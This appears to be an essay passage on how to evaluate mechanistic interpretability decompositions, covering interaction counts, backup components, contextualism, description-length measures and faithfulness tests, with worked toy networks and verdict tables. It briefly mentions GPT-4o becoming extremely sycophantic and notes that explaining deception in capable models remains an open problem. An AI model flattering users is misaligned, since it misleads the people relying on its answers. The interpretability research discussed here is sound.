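Every Φ and every φ is a continuous function of one variable, and only addition combines the inputs. A function of ten inputs needs 21 outer functions and 210 inner ones. The representation resembles the trick that turned a product of two neurons into a difference of squares, but it works for any continuous function. However, the one-variable functions are usually too irregular for anyone to understand.

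Counting the parts may not expose such constructions, because networks do not compute typical functions. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly all functions of n binary inputs need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is over 50,000 for 20 inputs. But *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into smaller functions, each depending on a small, fixed number of variables. The theorem also limits the number of pieces, which grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem).

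Gauderis and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a search for small pieces can succeed. It is less encouraging for the criterion, because a trained network is a function of this kind and so has short relations whether or not anyone understands it. And a polynomial number of pieces can still be billions.

### Limits set in advance

A defender of the criterion can reply that researchers don't have to allow these constructions. A researcher could decide before the experiment to use attention heads as her parts, to use at most 50 of them, and to add no intermediate parts. Once she has also fixed the behaviour measure and the baseline, the order of each interaction is a fact about the network. If three heads form a three-way AND, she cannot reduce it to effects of pairs of heads.

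A limit on the number of parts also makes a low count more informative. With 20 binary inputs and 100 NAND gates, each gate takes its two inputs from at most 120 signals, so there are at most 120²⁰⁰ circuits, or about 10⁴¹⁶. There are about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵³ functions of 20 binary inputs, so hardly any of them has such a small circuit. Finding one that matches a network's behaviour would therefore be a real discovery about the network.

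This reply seems right, but it changes the criterion. Much of the evidence now comes from how few parts the account uses and how accurate it is, and less from the number of terms in each relation. The limits also need reasons that don't depend on the results. Heads are a sensible choice for someone who plans to remove heads, and 50 might be as many as a reader can follow. If she tries ten feature dictionaries and reports the one with the shortest relations, she has not really set a limit in advance.

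Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest a check for this kind of freedom, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits to it cannot increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

They think explanations from sparse autoencoders may fail this check. Researchers often enlarge the dictionary, or let more features be active at once, without a clear justification. Some features also have little effect on what the model does, so one could change them freely without making the explanation less accurate.

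As a control, the researcher could also apply her whole procedure to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the relations there are just as short, the shortness probably comes from the procedure or the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

### Long relations that are easy to state

Suppose 101 parts take a majority vote, so that the behaviour measure is 1 if at least 51 of them are intact and 0 otherwise. The expansion includes a joint effect of all 101 parts, which is a relation of 102 terms. The best model with only single and pairwise terms explains 64% of the variance over equally likely settings. By the criterion, this system is about as holistic as a system can be, but a rule that fits in one short sentence gives the correct output for every setting.

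A ten-way AND is equally easy to state, and its order is ten. Nearly every function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to the 1,024 settings of ten parts also has order ten, but describing one would take a list of 1,024 answers. The order of an interaction therefore does not distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary table.

Long relations are not always hard to find, either. If ten parts out of a hundred form an AND, removing one part at a time from the intact network identifies all ten in a hundred experiments, because removing any of them reduces the measure to 0. Testing every set of ten would take trillions of experiments. One more experiment, with only the ten intact, would confirm that they are enough. This method would miss any part that has a backup, because removing that part alone would not reduce the measure to 0.

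### Parts whose role depends on context

A count can also be high because a part does different things in different circumstances. Some philosophers of science, called holists, conclude from this dependence on circumstances that we cannot explain a system by dividing it into parts. In *Getting over Atomism*, the philosopher Burnston argues that holists have refuted only atomism, the view that one should first state what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and then explain the whole from those separate functions.

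Burnston's alternative, contextualism, requires only that we can say what each part does in a given context, and that the parts differ in how their functions change between contexts. For example, neuroscientists used to describe an area of the visual cortex called MT as a processor of motion. Later work found that 94% of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth, so the area can't be split into a motion part and a depth part that each have a single function. MT has at least two functions, and the context determines which one matters.

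In another of his examples, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain. The same motor cortex cells contributed to both tasks, but their firing was related to the background electrical rhythm differently in each. Because each pattern recurred reliably, researchers could say what the cells contributed to each task, even though the contribution differed between the two.

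Holists also appeal to properties of whole networks, such as how many of the shortest paths between other areas pass through a particular one. Burnston replies that neuroscientists have used this measure to assign functions to parts. In studies of memory for places and for the order of events, the medial temporal lobe scored highest on it in both tasks, and the researchers proposed that it coordinates the other areas.

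Contextualism often adds just one term to a relation. For example, it changes "head D favours 'are'" to "head D favours 'are' when the subject is plural", which restores the term that Wimsatt would have said a careless researcher left out. One context can also replace many parts. If twenty other heads affect D only by indicating whether the text is in French, "in French" can stand for all twenty.

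Some critics foresee a regress, because whatever sets the context may itself depend on an earlier context. Burnston accepts that some systems could be so tightly connected that the regress never ends, but he thinks this should be settled by experiment. He doesn't claim that every complex system is decomposable, and most of the brain studies he cites are correlational. Researchers studying a language model also risk adding contexts until every sentence has its own, which would make their account a lookup table. It seems reasonable to require contexts that researchers can recognise before seeing what the network does.

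### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Similar arguments appear in the debate over whether mechanistic interpretability can work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend assuming that it will not. They describe AI models as complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of components. They expect explaining a model by its neurons and circuits to work no better than predicting the weather by tracing molecules, which meteorologists don't do.

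They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably be far smaller. An explanation that covers only the main patterns would leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record up to early 2025. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to identify components involved in one task, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind gave them a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to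 start from higher-level patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

The weather example supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument but doesn't illustrate the criterion well. Molecules in the air mostly collide two at a time, so the relations between them have few terms, and by the criterion they would be excellent parts for a theory of the weather. But there are too many molecules for them to be useful in forecasting. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about countless weak connections is likewise about the number of relations, not the number of terms in each.

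Williams and colleagues cite the essay and reject its description of the field as reductionist. They argue that a mechanistic approach need not favour the lowest level, a pluralism that also makes them doubt there is one true decomposition. If they are right, the patterns that representation engineering uses could be parts of a mechanism. The disagreement is partly about words because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Williams and colleagues' reply addresses the choice of level but not the problem of rare cases.

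Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers sceptics in general, including those who hold that faithful explanations become too complex to use as systems grow. He replies that biologists have not been discouraged from studying living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also gives examples of practical benefits, such as better model architectures that followed from the discovery of induction heads.

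Potts is less confident about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no role. His comparison with biology is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not show that the explanations will be short, since many explanations in biology are long.

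The best results so far are for narrow behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites induction heads and the name circuit as the strongest evidence for the approach, and describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour of GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in the most capable models. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases therefore seems the most important one for judging a decomposition. A researcher can test it by searching for the inputs and ablations on which her account does worst, and reporting that error as well as the average.

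### Two backups and one required part

A small invented network shows how much the verdict can depend on the way a researcher describes the parts. Its behaviour measure is

v = C·(A + B − AB) = AC + BC − ABC

with each part again coded as 1 or 0. The network needs C, and it also needs at least one of A and B, which are backups for each other.

The researcher first measures single parts and pairs with everything else at the baseline. No part has an effect alone, but A and C together add 1, as do B and C. If she stops there, she will predict 2 for the intact network, but the true value is 1. A and B make the same contribution, and she has counted it twice. The joint effect she left out is −1 and involves all three parts, so the relation has four terms.

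She would make a similar mistake if she started from the intact network. Removing A or B alone causes no loss, removing C causes a loss of 1, and removing A and B together also causes a loss of 1. She would predict from the single and pairwise losses that removing all three parts causes a loss of 2, although the network can lose at most 1.

Now let M be a module that works whenever A or B is intact. Then v = C·M, which has three terms and is right in all eight settings.

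| Parts intact | True value | Prediction from measured single and pairwise effects | Prediction from fitted single and pairwise effects | Prediction from C·M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 1.125 | 1 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| One part only | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A and B, or none | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |

The fitted model in the fourth column explains 93% of the variance, so a researcher who requires 85% could accept single and pairwise effects without introducing M.

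She has introduced M much as someone might build a long AND out of NAND gates. There are still three original parts, and the rule M = A + B − AB is a second relation of three terms. But M leads to new predictions that she can test. If A and B feed one shared signal, she should be able to find that signal in the network, restore it while A and B are both ablated, and see the behaviour return.

She could also reduce A and B to half strength. The formula A + B − AB then gives 0.75 for M. M would be 0.5 if it equals the larger of A and B, and 1 if it equals their sum capped at 1. All three rules agree when each part is fully on or fully off, so only interventions that set parts to intermediate strengths can distinguish them.

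### Ways to deal with a high count

Regrouping works best when a few parts have strong joint effects. For example, the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small could form one module, and their effects on one another would then be internal to it. But regrouping loses detail. A researcher who treats A and B as a single on-off switch cannot predict what happens when only A is missing. People who want to remove individual heads also need to know the rule inside the module.

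Restricting the inputs or the ablations can also shorten a relation. If C is always intact in the cases that matter, v becomes A + B − AB, which has three terms. If B is inactive on some kind of text, v is A·C there. This is contextualism in practice, and it is acceptable as long as the researcher states the restriction as part of her claim.

A higher-level variable can sometimes replace many parts. In the majority vote, let N be the number of intact parts. N is a plain sum, and the output depends only on whether N is at least 51, so every relation has two terms. Simon's average room temperature is another such variable. These variables are easier to defend if some activation in the network tracks them, because the researcher can then change that activation directly.

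If none of this helps, she can keep the short account and report the remainder. In the example with A, B and C, she would say that fitted single and pairwise effects predict the measure to within 0.125. Readers who need only a rough prediction could use that account, and others would know to look further. Each of these remedies also gives her another chance to fit the data, so she should test the revised account on ablations she did not use to choose the remedy.

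### Other tests of a decomposition

Researchers have and need other ways to judge an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that explained how a model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they were inconsistent with each other.

Faithfulness is the most common test for circuits, but it and the count can both miss the same error. Suppose the researcher claims that A and C are both required, and leaves out B. With everything else ablated, A and C reproduce the full behaviour, so the sufficiency score is 1. Removing them destroys the behaviour, so the necessity score is also 1. The relation has only three terms. The claim implies that removing A alone would reduce the measure to 0, but the measure would stay at 1.

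In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. That is a better test and could reveal B if B is active on ordinary inputs, but it would still miss a backup that stays dormant until A is absent.

Another option is to measure how long an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in the explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that counting entities treats a very simple entity the same as a very complex one. Counting terms has the same weakness, since a three-term relation might be a product or an arbitrary table.

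They also report that description length worked better than sparsity for training autoencoders. It gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size and avoided unwanted feature splitting. This makes sense because a bigger dictionary takes more bits to describe, so a lookup table no longer looks simple.

Gauderis and colleagues build a general framework on the same idea. They divide the length of an explanation into three costs:

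total length = wiring + components + interpretation

Wiring is the length needed to describe how the parts connect, components is the length needed to describe what each part does, and interpretation is the length needed to relate the parts to concepts people already have. One should prefer the shortest explanation that stays within a permitted error.

With these measures, we can identify constructions for which a count of terms is misleading. A NAND circuit has one very simple type of component but may need a vast amount of wiring. The Kolmogorov–Arnold formula has modest wiring, but its components can take a long description. A ten-way AND has eleven terms, yet its components and wiring are both easy to describe.

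Description length has problems too. The interpretation cost depends on who is reading, and nobody has a standard way to measure it. A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The hope that short descriptions will make sense to people depends on their conjecture of explanatory optimism, which says that people can understand most or all of what matters in an intelligent system's behaviour. They offer no arguments for it. Gauderis and colleagues don't assume it in their proofs, but they leave the automated search for short explanations to future work. Their permitted error also applies to each component, and small errors in many components could add up, as they did when transcoders fed into one another.

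Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more enthusiastic about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, with a bound still close to the true accuracy. The method therefore favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, but nobody yet knows how to get informative results for much larger models.

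Predicting the effects of new interventions tests sufficiency most directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "fruitfulness" for an explanation's success on data that were unavailable when it was formed, and count it among the most important explanatory virtues. A complete copy of the network would pass this test perfectly, so the test cannot replace a measure of length. It seems best to use prediction to decide which decompositions are sufficient, and description length to choose among those that are.

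The count still helps in planning predictions. If an account has no relation of more than three terms, it implies a definite result when three or more parts are removed at once, and those ablations are the most likely to prove it wrong. Researchers still have to choose how much error to permit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at some level of precision, and that even how to measure precision depends on what the explanation is for.

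### Verdicts by count and error

In the table, a count is low if no relation has more than three terms. The researcher must choose the parts before running the new ablations. The examples assume that she permits an error of 0.1 in any one ablation.

| Count | Error on new ablations | Verdict | Next step | Example from the network with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Within the limit | Sufficient for the kinds of ablation tested | Try other kinds of ablation and another choice of parts | "The network needs C and M", where M works if A or B is intact |
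| Low | Above the limit | Not sufficient, however faithful the circuit is | Look for missing parts, especially backups | "The network needs A and C" |
| High | Within the limit | Sufficient for the kinds of ablation tested, but possibly hard to follow | Check whether a short rule or a regrouping describes it | "The network needs C and at least one of A and B" |
| High | Above the limit | Not sufficient | Correct the rule, change the parts or narrow the claim | "The network needs A, B and C" |
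| Low or high | Not measured | No verdict | Fix the permitted error and run new ablations | Any of these claims before a test |
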